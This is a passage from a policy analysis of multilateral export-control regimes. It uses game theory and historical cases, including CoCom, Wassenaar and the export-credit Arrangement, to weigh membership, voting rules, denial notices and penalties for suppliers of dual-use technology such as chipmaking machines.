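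Aumann's argument is therefore too strong as a prediction, at least for students playing for small sums, who sometimes believe and keep promises that they could profitably have faked. But the prisoner's dilemma result suggests that officials should work out which game a supplier is in before they rely on its assurances. Charness's results also give some support to having one government declare its policy first and the others respond, since the simultaneous declarations in Manchester did much worse. A declaration made after a government has privately settled its licensing policy probably deserves less trust than one made before.

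### Captive markets and doubts about concern

Promises become more believable when exporters don't compete for the same customers. García-Alonso and Hartley consider the extreme case of captive markets, in which a firm's profit doesn't depend on what its rival sells. Suppose each firm earns 12 from the better version and 10 from the older one. At φ = 8, a government that exports gets −4 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by deceiving the partner. This game is a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and talking beforehand should help.

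Captive markets also make restraint less risky. The profit lost by restricting falls from 6 to 2, and the confidence a government needs before restricting falls from 75 percent to 25 percent. The two thresholds coincide at φ = 2, so in this example the prisoner's dilemma disappears. An analyst should therefore ask whether a buyer that lost one supplier would switch to another. Existing fleets, software and maintenance contracts can tie a customer to one maker, while a rival can more easily win a customer that is building a new plant.

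Doubt about the other government's concern has the opposite effect. If government 1 thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that government 2's φ is above 6, it can't be more than 60 percent confident that government 2 will restrict. If government 1's own φ is 8, it needs to be 75 percent confident before it will restrict, so there is no equilibrium in which both restrict, even if government 2 is very worried about the target. García-Alonso and Hartley observe that a concerned government has an interest in making its concern known.

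An unconcerned government also has an interest in claiming to be concerned, because at φ = 4 it gets 8 if the other government believes it and 4 if not, so the claim alone is not enough to show concern. García-Alonso and Hartley see national export controls and agreed lists as signals of concern. This seems partly right, since passing a licensing law takes effort and listing an item shows that a government recognises the risk. But a member of the present regimes can list an item and still license its sale. Turning down a large order, at a cost that partners can see, is better evidence of concern.

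### Putting numbers on a real supplier

For an actual supplier the costs of restraint will rarely be the same in both cases. Let A be what restricting costs the country if the others restrict, B what it costs if the others sell, and S what the country thinks denial is worth. Restraint gains S − A in the first case and loses B in the second, so the confidence needed is

p = B ÷ (B + S − A)

If A is greater than S, no amount of confidence is enough.

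The estimate of A and B starts with the supplier's revenue from the target, counting only items the regime would control. If a firm makes 20 percent of its sales in the target country and half of those are of controlled models, 10 percent of its revenue is at stake. The firm will recover some of that by selling older models or selling to other buyers, especially if it has a waiting list. Published figures usually give the gross loss. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), for instance, quotes a report that export restrictions would "slice off $8 billion in sales" from a single quarter at Nvidia. An official would need to know how much of that was profit, and how many of the chips Nvidia could have sold elsewhere.

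García-Alonso and Hartley list other economic harms from a full export ban: lost jobs, more expensive equipment for the country's own forces, and the expense of either keeping idle factories open or closing and restarting them between orders. The effect on later products is harder to estimate. According to one analysis cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, lost revenue can weaken American firms' research, but another cited there found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

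S is the least certain input. One test, based on García-Alonso and Hartley's definition of a concerned government, is whether the government would withhold the item if only its own firm could make it. Past refusals help to answer this. If a government turned down a €500 million profit when it expected others to refuse as well, denial was worth at least that much to it. Past sales are weaker evidence, because even a deeply concerned government will sell if it expects its competitors to. Toshiba, for example, changed its mind about selling to the Soviets after French sales. An analyst who infers indifference from past exports may therefore dismiss a supplier that would have refused to sell if assured that others would too.

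Retaliation by the target adds to both A and B. Total trade with the target is a poor measure of a supplier's exposure to retaliation. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), one country can extract a concession from another only if a breakdown in trade would hurt the victim more than the coercer. A country is therefore safer if the coercer can't easily replace its exports, and more exposed if it depends on the coercer's market. A supplier that withholds one tool but still sells the target other goods it badly needs is safer than one that mainly sells it wine. Retaliation can also be covert. Yoo and Lee's *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* examined 747,716 observations from 2001 to 2020, each covering one country's conduct towards another in one year. Countries under export sanctions were more likely to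 conduct cyberespionage against the governments that had imposed them. Because hostile countries are more likely both to face sanctions and to spy, Yoo and Lee used a statistical method designed to account for that overlap.

Lobbying affects how much weight a government gives to its firm's profit. In García-Alonso and Hartley's formula, counting each unit of profit as 1.5 units is equivalent to dividing φ by 1.5. A government at φ = 8 then behaves as if φ were 5.3, which is below the threshold of 6, so a problem of confidence becomes a prisoner's dilemma. No one can observe the weight on profit directly, but signs of it include how concentrated the jobs are, whether the state owns part of the firm, and whether the economics or defence ministry has the final say on licences.

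In an invented example, a supplier country's firm earns €600 million a year from the target if everyone sells, €300 million if everyone restricts, €900 million if it alone sells, and €150 million if it alone restricts. Retaliation would cost the country €100 million if it restricted along with the others and €250 million if the target could single it out. The government values denying the target the technology at €1 billion a year.

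| What the estimate includes | A (€ million) | B (€ million) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 600 | 450 | 53% |
| Profit and retaliation | 700 | 700 | 70% |
| The same, with profit counted at 1.2 times its value | 820 | 790 | 81% |
| The same, with profit counted at 1.5 times its value | 1,000 | 925 | 100% |

Above a weight of 1.5, the government would sell even if it were certain the others would not, though it would still prefer joint restraint to joint sales. The result is sensitive to the value of denial, S. In the second row, lowering S to €800 million raises the required confidence to 88 percent, and raising it to €1.3 billion lowers it to 54 percent. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and may still be enough to separate suppliers that need assurance from those that need an inducement. The Dutch and Japanese governments had to weigh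 the same quantities when Washington asked them to restrict chipmaking equipment.

Some suppliers of inferior versions may have a commercial reason to restrict the quality of their exports. García-Alonso and Hartley use economic models of markets with high-end and low-end sellers to argue that a low-end exporter prefers to keep a gap between its product and the best one, since similar products compete harder on price. If the high-end exporters lowered the quality they sell, the low-end exporter would lower its own too, even if its government cared nothing for security. This applies only while the restricted quality stays above the best that the low-end exporter can make. It also assumes that the low-end exporter serves poorer customers. If a country targeted by the controls can afford the best product but can't get it, the low-end exporter has a strong reason to improve its own.

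### How the export-credit rules came under strain

Direct evidence on why members comply with export controls is scarce, partly because governments keep licensing decisions confidential. Indirect evidence comes from export credit, the loans and guarantees that governments give to help foreign customers buy their exports. Since 1978 a group of mostly rich countries has followed a non-binding agreement, known as the Arrangement, that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for this credit, so that exporters compete on their products instead of on subsidised credit. China stayed outside the Arrangement and became the world's largest provider of export credit.

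*Cascading Noncompliance*, by Bunte, Gertz and Zeitz, models how members respond when other countries ignore the rules. A member's gain from complying is a fixed benefit, minus a fixed cost, minus the sum of its exposures to competition from each country that ignores the rules. The paper's example has three members, South Korea, Canada and France, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. While each has an exposure of 0.2 to China, which ignores the rules, complying is worth 0.3 to all three. When Korea's exposure to China rises to 0.6, complying is worth −0.1 to Korea, so it stops. Canada and France each have an exposure of 0.4 to Korea, so complying is now worth −0.1 to them as well, although their exposure to China hasn't changed.

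To test this, Bunte and colleagues measured how closely each member's export markets resembled China's, and used official reports and interviews to trace who moved away from the rules and when. Japan and South Korea had the most similar markets and moved first. They shifted their lending into products that the Arrangement didn't cover, without withdrawing or openly breaking the limits. By 2017, only about 3 percent of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation's finance was traditional export credit. New Zealand, Australia and Canada, which competed with Japan and Korea as well as with China, loosened their own programmes later. Austria, which had only moderate exposure to China, halved the share of Austrian content it required in the exports it financed. Its officials cited competition from other European agencies.

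Bunte and colleagues use this single case to trace a mechanism and don't estimate the size of the effect. The claim about who moved first rests on two neighbouring countries that differ from the other members in many ways. The index also compares where countries sell, which isn't quite the same as whether their firms sell competing goods. Bunte and colleagues considered two other explanations. A loss of American leadership would have affected all members at about the same time, but they left in sequence. A tradition of state involvement in the economy fits Japan and Korea, but Britain and Canada, which lack one, also found inventive ways around the rules. The published article, *Cascading Noncompliance* (2021), describes the later defectors as reacting to both China and the first defectors, so the two pressures are hard to separate.

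The Arrangement has recovered somewhat since then. According to the *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* by EXIM, the American export credit agency, lending under the rules rose from $66.9 billion in 2016 to $98.5 billion in 2025. Its share of all the longer-term official support that the agency tracks rose from 29 percent to 50 percent. Part of the change in share reflects a fall in recorded Chinese lending, and much of the latest increase came from cruise ships financed by Italy and a nuclear project financed by France. Japan provided only $0.1 billion of credit tied to its exports in 2025, while South Korea provided $7.5 billion.

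The cascade stopped short of collapse, but members had also relaxed the rules, so some of the renewed compliance is with easier rules. The Council of the EU's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026) describes a 2023 revision that adapted repayment terms to the market, and says that members' growing use of finance outside the rules still threatens fair competition. The EU and ten other governments suspended talks with China and others on a wider agreement in 2020. Exporters continue to press for changes, and Business at OECD's *Towards a More Coherent and Competitive Export Finance Framework* (2026) points to the growing role of countries outside the Arrangement.

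Like the Arrangement, export-control regimes are informal, have no penalties of their own, and have members whose firms compete with one another. Bunte and colleagues group the Missile Technology Control Regime with the Arrangement as a club of large economies that China is outside. The commercial half of the argument therefore applies to export-control regimes fairly well. If an outside seller appears, the first members to watch are those whose firms compete with it most directly, followed by the members that compete with them.

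Bunte and colleagues assume that every member benefits equally from complying. That simplification is reasonable for savings on subsidies, but it does not carry over to security, because suppliers' concern about a target varies widely. A country close to the target may be both the most exposed to trade with it and the most afraid of its army. That fear could keep the country in the regime after a distant member with less trade at stake had left.

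The damage may also spread differently. An export credit agency that ignores the rules hurts each competitor to some degree, but the remaining members still save money by restraining themselves. Controls on AI chips would erode similarly. With a weakest-link tool, however, once an outsider sells an equally good product, even members with no commercial exposure to that seller have no security reason left to restrict.

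## Choosing the founding members and the rules they accept

The obvious founders of a regime are the governments of all the capable suppliers, because an outsider with an equally good product can remove everyone else's reason to restrict. But some of those governments may see no threat in the target, and if each has a veto, the regime may never control anything important. How much this disagreement matters depends on the rules. Beck (2000) argues in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes* that informal promises could be enough among governments that share the same security concerns. Beck adds that a regime could also tolerate members who had joined for the trade benefits if the others could veto their exports and identify violations. A regime should avoid Wassenaar's combination of members who disagree about the target and rules that let each member decide its own sales.

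### Who has to belong at the start

For a weakest-link item, where a sale by any one supplier can defeat the controls, the founding members need to include every capable supplier. A best-shot item requires only one government that can block the sale, plus any others willing to share the cost. Neither type requires countries that make nothing relevant to be founding members.

*Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* (2004), a University of Georgia study, came to a similar view. Its case studies of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group showed that many members had no relevant programmes and nothing to export. The study concluded that mixing suppliers with non-suppliers in bodies that decide by consensus had become counterproductive, and recommended admitting only active exporters. A government with no sales at stake can block a control as easily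 as the main producer can, and it can also support controls whose costs fall entirely on other countries.

"Active exporters" may be too narrow a test. It excludes countries whose firms could start making the item within a year or two, and those firms' first customer might well be a target of the controls that nobody else will supply. It also excludes countries that goods only pass through, where a trader in a busy port can defeat a control without making anything. The Australia Group allows for transit countries by accepting a "manufacturer, exporter or transshipper" of the items it controls.

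The arguments for a broader membership are legitimacy and information. Critics can easily accuse a small group of rich countries that withholds technology of protecting its own lead. That accusation is less convincing when the membership is larger and more varied. But countries can support a regime without having a vote in it. Brockmann reports that a growing number of non-members voluntarily follow the regimes' guidelines and adopt their control lists. Some officials also prefer to have a difficult supplier such as Russia as a member because they hope to influence its conduct.

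The information argument is that a buyer who shops around applies for licences in several countries, and each licensing office sees only the applications it receives. But membership doesn't guarantee that a government will share what it sees. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 951 notices of refused licences across the four regimes. Three countries had sent 66 percent of them. Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never sent one. Some of these members may have had nothing to report, which would support the Georgia study's point.

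CoCom tried giving outsiders a role without a vote. From 1984 its members sought agreements with neutral European countries and newly industrialising ones to apply similar controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) judged the results limited, because few CoCom members pursued such agreements and the countries that signed enforced them unevenly. The report also predicted that these countries would become less willing, as their products improved, to submit valuable exports to a group in which they had no vote. It suggested letting the fully cooperative ones observe and contribute when members drew up lists and reviewed cases. This status seems suitable for a transit country or a minor producer, but a government that could supply the target by itself will probably want a full say.

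Founders must also be able to do what they promise. Argentina and Russia joined Wassenaar when it started in 1996, but American officials told GAO that neither had an effective export-control system at the time. Argentina's controls on dual-use goods took effect only in June 2000. Richer countries can have gaps too. Wolf (2023) reports in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* that most American allies had to use their sanctions laws to restrict exports to Russia in 2022, because their export-control laws generally gave them no power to act outside the existing regimes. Wolf, who ran export administration at the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, proposes that participating governments have legal authority to control unlisted goods, exports to particular buyers or countries, and the activities of their own citizens. Organisers can check for most of these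 powers by reading each candidate's statutes before the first meeting.

### What a veto protects

A unanimity rule favours strict governments when members must approve a sale, and lax ones when they must agree to a new control, because a single objection is enough to block either. CoCom required unanimity for both. A lax government could keep an item off the control list, but once the item was on it, a strict government could stop a sale. The present regimes don't vote on sales, so strict governments can no longer veto them.

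Unanimity is harder to reach with more members, even when all of them act in good faith. If each government independently has a 98 percent chance of accepting a proposal, seven governments would all accept it 87 percent of the time, but all 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would accept it only 43 percent of the time. Disagreement about the target is a bigger obstacle, because a government that rejects the purpose of a control will object however often the others propose it.

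Russia's conduct shows how a member can hinder a regime that works by consensus, and how hard the effect is to measure. Specialists told GAO that Russia had obstructed consensus in all three regimes it belonged to. The issues included adding information to denial notices and being more open about small-arms deliveries. One government said agreement came more easily in the Australia Group because Russia wasn't a member. Wassenaar members also tried repeatedly to name countries of concern, or even regions of unrest, and failed each time.

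Twenty years later, Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, accused Russia in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) of using the consensus rule to keep Wassenaar and the missile regime from adapting. He said members could neither add new technologies fast enough nor relax controls on older ones that had become widely available. Ford is not a neutral source, since he wants the West to treat Russia as a target, and Wassenaar members did agree to control some chipmaking items in time for the EU's 2026 update. But Russia would not approve a list of targets that included itself, however much the procedures improved.

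Members could instead decide by vote. Beck and Gahlaut, in *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, proposed merging the four regimes into one, with majority votes on admissions and violations. In votes on control lists, suppliers of an item would have more votes than countries it passed through. Sales to buyers on a sensitive list would need approval from two thirds of the members. Officials objected that negotiations would produce only the weakest rules every member would accept, and that the four memberships differed too much to merge. The United States also found the veto useful, for example to stop other members from removing an item from a list. Beck and Gahlaut answered that governments could keep the old regimes until they were satisfied that the new one was better.

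Any voting scheme faces a harder problem when a supplier country loses the vote. Its government still issues its own export licences, and if its firms make the only good substitute, the majority needs its cooperation more than it needs theirs. Majority rule can therefore work only where governments value their place in the regime more than the sales they might lose. CoCom's unanimity rule at least meant that no government had to list an item against its will.

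### Proposals for a regime of a few suppliers

Ford would leave the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes largely alone, because even hostile great powers have an interest in keeping such weapons from more countries. For advanced conventional technology, Ford proposes "sub-regimes" of like-minded suppliers working alongside Wassenaar. For example, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom would form a group to control semiconductor technology bound for China.

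That list shows how easily organisers can focus on like-minded countries and overlook important suppliers. It omits Germany, whose firms supply optics and high-powered lasers for ASML's most advanced lithography machines and also make some chipmaking tools. Dutch controls can keep the finished machines out of China, but they can't stop a German firm from selling optics to a Chinese company trying to build its own. Ford offered the list only as an example, and organisers could fix it by checking it against the suppliers at each step of production.

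Wolf proposes a broader, permanent fifth regime alongside the existing four. Its members would pursue the aims that Russia and its allies block in those regimes, and would also address matters outside the current mandates, including economic security and human rights. More than 30 countries joined the United States in imposing controls on Russia from 2022. Wolf sees this as evidence that allies can still act together, but worries that the cooperation will fade unless governments write it into their laws.

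Wolf also reports objections from others in the field. Some say that countries see no incentive to join a body that would produce more controls on their own firms, and that those most exposed to China fear retaliation. Foreign commentators have said that it is better to let the United States restrict its companies and then take those companies' customers. The sole exporter faces the same temptation in García-Alonso and Hartley's game, and changing the membership doesn't remove it, so a founder in that position needs an inducement.

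Other critics doubt that the members would have a lasting common purpose. No government has a clear idea of which technologies the regime would cover or who should found it, and agreement on general principles tends not to last. These critics prefer separate arrangements for each technology and target. Their objection to Wolf's broad mandate is reasonable, but it applies much less to Ford's smaller groups, which are close to what the critics want.

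The effort might also harm the existing regimes' work on arms control, and China could tell non-aligned countries that an elite was hoarding technology. Allied officials dislike naming targets, and their licensing staff are already overstretched. Some would rather reform Wassenaar, but that seems the least promising suggestion because it would need Russia's consent. Wolf considers these concerns valid but surmountable and leaves the detailed answers to later work.

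The case for starting small is strong when a few governments control all the good substitutes and agree on the target, but much weaker when a capable supplier stays outside. Ford acknowledges that CoCom's success may not be fully repeatable because China already has considerable technology of its own.

### Common lists and national discretion

A common list shows each member what its partners have promised to control. Without one, a government that learns of a partner's sale can't tell whether the partner broke its commitment to the regime or only disagreed about what to control. The list reduces this doubt about other governments' intentions, provided that they all adopt it at about the same time.

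Members often adopt agreed changes to a regime's control list at different times. GAO found that the EU adopted the Wassenaar Arrangement's changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. Members can also apply the same entry differently. In early 2002 both the American and the Wassenaar lists required a licence for computers above 28,000 MTOPS, a measure of processing speed. But an American exception let firms ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence. Wassenaar members raised their own threshold to that level eight months after the United States announced the change, and several accused the United States of acting alone.

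National discretion over licences makes a regime easier to join, and it does little harm among governments that would refuse the same buyers anyway. But it does not restrain a government that has a lasting incentive to sell. Beck and Gahlaut cite reports that Germany and Sweden had allowed exports of electron-beam machines for chipmaking to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, when the United States routinely barred its own firms from selling SMIC such machines.

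Members can also have discretion over how to interpret a rule. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed not to supply countries that kept some of their nuclear facilities outside international inspection. At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of the 34 members declared that a planned Russian shipment of fuel to India's Tarapur reactors would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia sent the fuel in January 2001, relying on an exemption for safety.

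### Notices of refusal and the no-undercut rule

A denial notice tells other members that a government has refused a licence, so that the buyer can't simply try the next supplier. Members of the Australia Group also follow a no-undercut rule, which the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out. It works as follows:

1. A member refuses a licence for a listed item and notifies the others.
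2. A second member receives an application and checks it against the notices. It looks for an "essentially identical" export, which means the same chemical or biological agent or, for equipment, similar specifications and performance and the same consignee (the named recipient).
3. If there is a match, and the refusal has neither expired nor been withdrawn, the second member consults the first before granting a licence.
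4. The second member then makes its own decision.

If one member country refuses to sell a fermenter to a research institute, and the institute orders a similar one from a firm in another member country, the second government has to hear the first one's reasons for refusing, which may change its mind. If the institute orders through a newly created trading company instead, the rule may not apply because the consignee is different. The rule also does not apply if the first government refused an unlisted fermenter under a catch-all clause.

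The rule also depends on members receiving notice of each refusal. GAO found that the United States had not told the Australia Group about 27 refusals between 1996 and 2002, 15 of them for chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department said it had refused these licences for other reasons and so didn't have to report them, but the group's secretariat disagreed. Several governments, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged firms from applying for licences they were likely to refuse, which produced no notice. Wassenaar members sent only about 36 percent of their notices on time, though the secretariat cautioned that its database was incomplete. The missile regime circulated notices once a month on paper. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month gave a buyer more than enough time to find another source.

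Members had no good way to check whether others were following the no-undercut rule. The three regimes with such a rule collected reports of refused licences but not of approved ones, so if a government skipped the consultation and granted the licence, the other members had no record of it. In 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report approvals too, but some members worried about revealing commercial secrets. One State Department official believed that members policed themselves and that such reports were unnecessary.

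Even a perfect system of denial notices would help only with some suppliers. In the earlier numerical game, a government with a security concern of φ = 8 wants to restrict if it is confident that its rival will. A notice that the rival has just refused the same buyer gives it that confidence, at least when there are only two suppliers. A government at φ = 4 does better by selling when its rival restricts, and it learns from the notice which customer has nobody else to buy from. Denial notices and consultation can therefore reduce doubt about others' intentions, but they may strengthen an existing temptation to sell.

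### Prior approval and CoCom's exceptions

Prior approval requires a member to get the others' consent before it licenses a sale. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes how CoCom did this. Its industrial list had three parts. Members could sell items on List I to communist countries only with special permission, and items on List II only up to set quantities. They could sell items on List III freely, but had to monitor their use and report the sales. A government that wanted an exception submitted the case in Paris, where delegates met every week. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, with extensions if they could not.

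In the two-supplier game, prior approval removes the chance to be the sole exporter, as long as governments obey the veto. That leaves joint restraint and joint export, and a government at φ = 4 prefers restraint, which has a payoff of 6 instead of 4. The rule therefore deals with temptation as well as doubt. It can't make obedience worthwhile by itself, because defying the veto would still have a payoff of 8, but it forces a tempted government to choose between asking openly and cheating. CoCom had no power of enforcement, yet members formally overrode an objection in the national interest only about 12 times in 30 years. They also kept some awkward cases out of the committee. Britain, for example, raised its first proposal to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments.

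The requests themselves became a problem. In the mid-1970s CoCom considered more than a thousand a year and refused very few.

| Year | Requests considered | Approved | Refused | Value approved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 119 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 185 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 162 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 214 |

The remaining cases were pending or withdrawn. Approved exceptions had been worth only $11 million in 1967. The number of requests fell after 1975, but the average approved sale grew from about $96,000 in 1974 to $256,000 in 1977, much faster than inflation.

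For much of this trade, a rule that had started as an embargo with exceptions was working as a slow licensing system. The figures don't prove that CoCom let everything through, because firms had little reason to submit requests they expected to be refused, delegates could approve a request in part, and the most dangerous items may never have reached the delegates.

Computers made up 63 percent of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved in 1977, leaving aside a few unusually large cases from earlier years. American firms led the computer industry, so the United States submitted about two in five requests for exceptions, more than any other member, despite its reputation as the strictest. Other members blocked practically none of the American requests, while the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. It also caused the worst delays, and some foreign officials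 and businessmen suspected it of holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials thought that members in general opposed exports of products they couldn't yet make and dropped their objections once they could.

Each exception seems to have made the next one harder to refuse. Because the list lagged behind technology, it covered many ordinary sales, each too small to be worth a quarrel between allies. Every approval gave the next applicant a precedent, and a government that kept asking for exceptions could not easily refuse them to others. By 1991 the National Academies were recommending that CoCom shorten the industrial list and make approval the rule and refusal the exception for civilian buyers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, whenever members could verify the end use.

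A new regime could slow this process by requiring prior approval for only a few items and removing any item whose sale members routinely approve. It could also publish the share of requests that each member makes and the share that each one blocks. These figures would have revealed CoCom's trouble early, and publishing them discloses no commercial secrets.

### Unlisted goods and servicing

Catch-all clauses deal with buyers who get around the control list. Ford notes that countries such as North Korea and Iran have shifted to buying components just below the listed thresholds and assembling them after delivery. Under the Australia Group's clause, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the government has told it that the item may be meant for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

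Governments differ over how much an exporter must know before they can require a licence or prosecute. GAO found that some had to prove certain knowledge, while for others, including the United States, suspicion was enough. A buyer can look for the country with the most demanding standard of proof. Because the no-undercut rule excludes catch-all refusals, a second supplier can sell the item without consulting anyone. The Australia Group encourages members to share these refusals, and a new regime could require consultation on them. Consultation would help governments that share a concern but have different information, though it would not restrain a government that wanted the sale.

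A list of controlled goods also doesn't cover the engineers who install and repair them. The American rules of October 2022 restricted how US citizens and companies could help develop, make or repair chipmaking equipment in China. The agreement that the Dutch and Japanese governments were close to reaching with Washington in early 2023 had no matching provision, according to Wolf, so Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell services that their American competitors could not.

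Controls on servicing give suppliers some leverage over machines the target already owns, because complex equipment needs spare parts, software and skilled repair. One government can withhold servicing alone if only the maker's engineers can do the work, but if engineers from several countries can do it, servicing becomes another weakest-link item and every member needs the same rule. Each member also needs legal power over what its citizens do abroad, because a repair can take place without any goods crossing a border. Besides the lost service contracts, the rule may reduce makers' equipment sales, because buyers who fear losing support have a reason to choose another maker, even for unrestricted equipment.

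The table matches these rules to the kinds of supplier group in which they are most likely to work.

| Supplier group | Main problem | Rules that fit | Where they are likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few suppliers that all fear the target | Doubt about what the others will do | Common list, fast denial notices, no-undercut consultation covering catch-all refusals | Late or missing notices |
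| A few suppliers, some of them tempted to sell | Standing temptation | Prior approval for a short list, backed by an inducement | Routine exceptions, or open defiance of a veto |
| Many suppliers that disagree about the target | No common purpose | Common list and national discretion, with a smaller group controlling sales to the disputed target | A capable supplier outside the smaller group |
| Suppliers whose machines the target already uses | Continuing sales of parts and repairs | Matching controls on parts, software and servicing | Independent engineers, or a member without legal power over its citizens' work |

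## Setting inducements and raising them as the controls take effect

A government that gains by selling will keep to an agreement only if an inducement makes restraint worth at least as much as the sale. Members are likely to estimate how large the inducement must be when they found a regime, based on trade at the time. But if the controls work, the target runs short of the item and the first supplier to break the agreement can charge far more than before, so an inducement that was large enough in the first year may be too small by the fifth.

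### What a lone seller can charge

Suppose two firms sell a chipmaking machine that costs €60 million to build. Competition holds the price at €80 million, so each sale earns €20 million. The machine will add €150 million to the buyer's income, leaving the buyer €70 million better off after paying for it. Once both firms stop selling, the buyer would pay up to €150 million to the first one to resume. That firm could then earn up to €90 million on one machine.

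In the earlier two-supplier game, a government with a security concern of φ = 4 gets 6 from joint restraint and 8 as the sole exporter, so it gains 2 by defecting. If scarcity raises the sole exporter's profit from 16 to 22, the payoff from defecting rises to 14 and the gain to 8, even though the agreement's text and the government's view of the target have not changed.

Scarcity also gives governments that worry more a reason to sell. With a lone-seller profit of 22, a government that trusts the other to restrict will do so itself only if its φ is above 12, up from 6. A government at φ = 8, which used to need only reassurance, now gains 4 by selling.

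The premium may take time to appear. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms stockpiled chips, lithography machines and chemicals after Washington announced its controls and before its partners announced theirs. A buyer with a large stockpile does not need to pay extra, so members could face little temptation at first and conclude that their inducements are adequate.

Some firms also hold back for their own reasons. German and French officials interviewed in the 1970s for *Multilateral Export Control Policy* thought companies avoided selling the Soviet Union their latest technology because they feared creating a competitor. That fear should be strongest for machines the buyer can copy, though a large enough premium could overcome it.

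### Why deeper agreements need stronger penalties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments will mostly keep a shallow agreement even without the threat of penalties, because it requires little they weren't already planning to do. Good compliance with such agreements is therefore weak evidence about whether penalties matter. They compare this compliance to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music.

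In their worked example, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods and consider cutting their tariffs by the same proportion. Both would gain if both cut, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. To deter this, each threatens to abandon the agreement for a set number of periods after any violation. Each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before it, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

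A 5 percent cut requires two periods of punishment, because a country would still gain from cheating if the punishment were any shorter. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. The two countries could not sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, even if a single violation ended cooperation for good.

That figure depends on the payoffs and the discount rate in the example, so export-control officials can't apply it to their own negotiations. The required penalty should still rise as the agreement deepens, and there should still be a limit beyond which threats stop working. The violator must still lose at least as much as it gained from the violation, whether or not that matches the harm to others. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of a pollution agreement. Deterring a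 state that would save $20 million by breaking it takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save $2 million.

Tariff negotiators choose the depth of their commitments when they sign an agreement. In an export-control regime, commitments can deepen without a new agreement. For example, a ban on one model of machine may require members to give up much more profitable sales in its fifth year than in its first, even though its wording hasn't changed.

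### Retaliation, fines and the chance of being caught

Members of a regime decide repeatedly whether to restrict sales, so a government that sells this year may find its partners selling next year. How much that prospect deters it depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), the weight it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. *Towards Harmonious Coexistence in the Unlicensed Spectrum*, which applies repeated games to network operators sharing radio frequencies, gives δ a second meaning, the probability that the game continues for another round. At δ = 0.5, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2.

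Suppose each government restricts until the other exports, and from then on exports for ever. A government at φ = 4 can have 6 every year, or 8 once followed by 4 every year. It restricts if

6 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 4δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. When scarcity raises the 8 to 14, δ has to be at least 0.8.

The same method gives a threshold of 0.25 for the laboratory game in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. In that game, each player earns 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The experimenters expected players to learn to cooperate when the chance of another round was 7/8 and to defect when it was 1/8.

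A government that discounts the future at 5 percent a year easily passes the test of 0.8 if it is sure the regime will last. If it isn't sure, its discount factor is 0.95 times the chance that the regime survives another year. That chance must be at least 53 percent before scarcity and 84 percent afterwards. Doubts about the regime's future can therefore lead governments to defect and so end the regime.

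The leading member can create such doubts by changing its own policy. According to Lind and Mastanduno, in 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again by August, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. An ally asked to give up sales has reason to wonder whether the United States will drop the restrictions in its next trade negotiation.

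Retaliation could also be temporary. In the two-supplier game, each year of joint export lowers the defector's payoff by 2 compared with joint restraint. At δ = 0.95, deterring a government at φ = 4 takes two years of retaliation before scarcity and five years afterwards. If the other government has the same concern, each year of retaliation lowers its payoff by 2 too, so a threat of longer retaliation is also harder to believe.

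Retaliation in kind has a worse problem when the item is a machine. A country can raise a tariff for two years and then lower it, but if members respond to a prohibited sale by selling machines of their own, the country under controls keeps them after the punishment ends. Members would do better to punish a defector another way. Downs points out that governments don't have to answer pollution with pollution, and suggests fines, withdrawing diplomats or halting talks on an unrelated subject.

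A fine has to allow for defections that nobody notices. If members detect half of them, the expected fine is half the stated one, so the fine must be 4 to offset a gain of 2. Once scarcity raises the gain to 8, the fine must be 16. In general,

required fine = gain from defecting ÷ probability of detection

If sellers also get better at hiding their sales and detection falls to 25 percent, the fine must rise to 32. Someone must also be willing to impose it, and Downs notes that when the benefit is a public good, each member's incentive to punish a violator falls as membership grows.

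### What the evidence on enforcement supports

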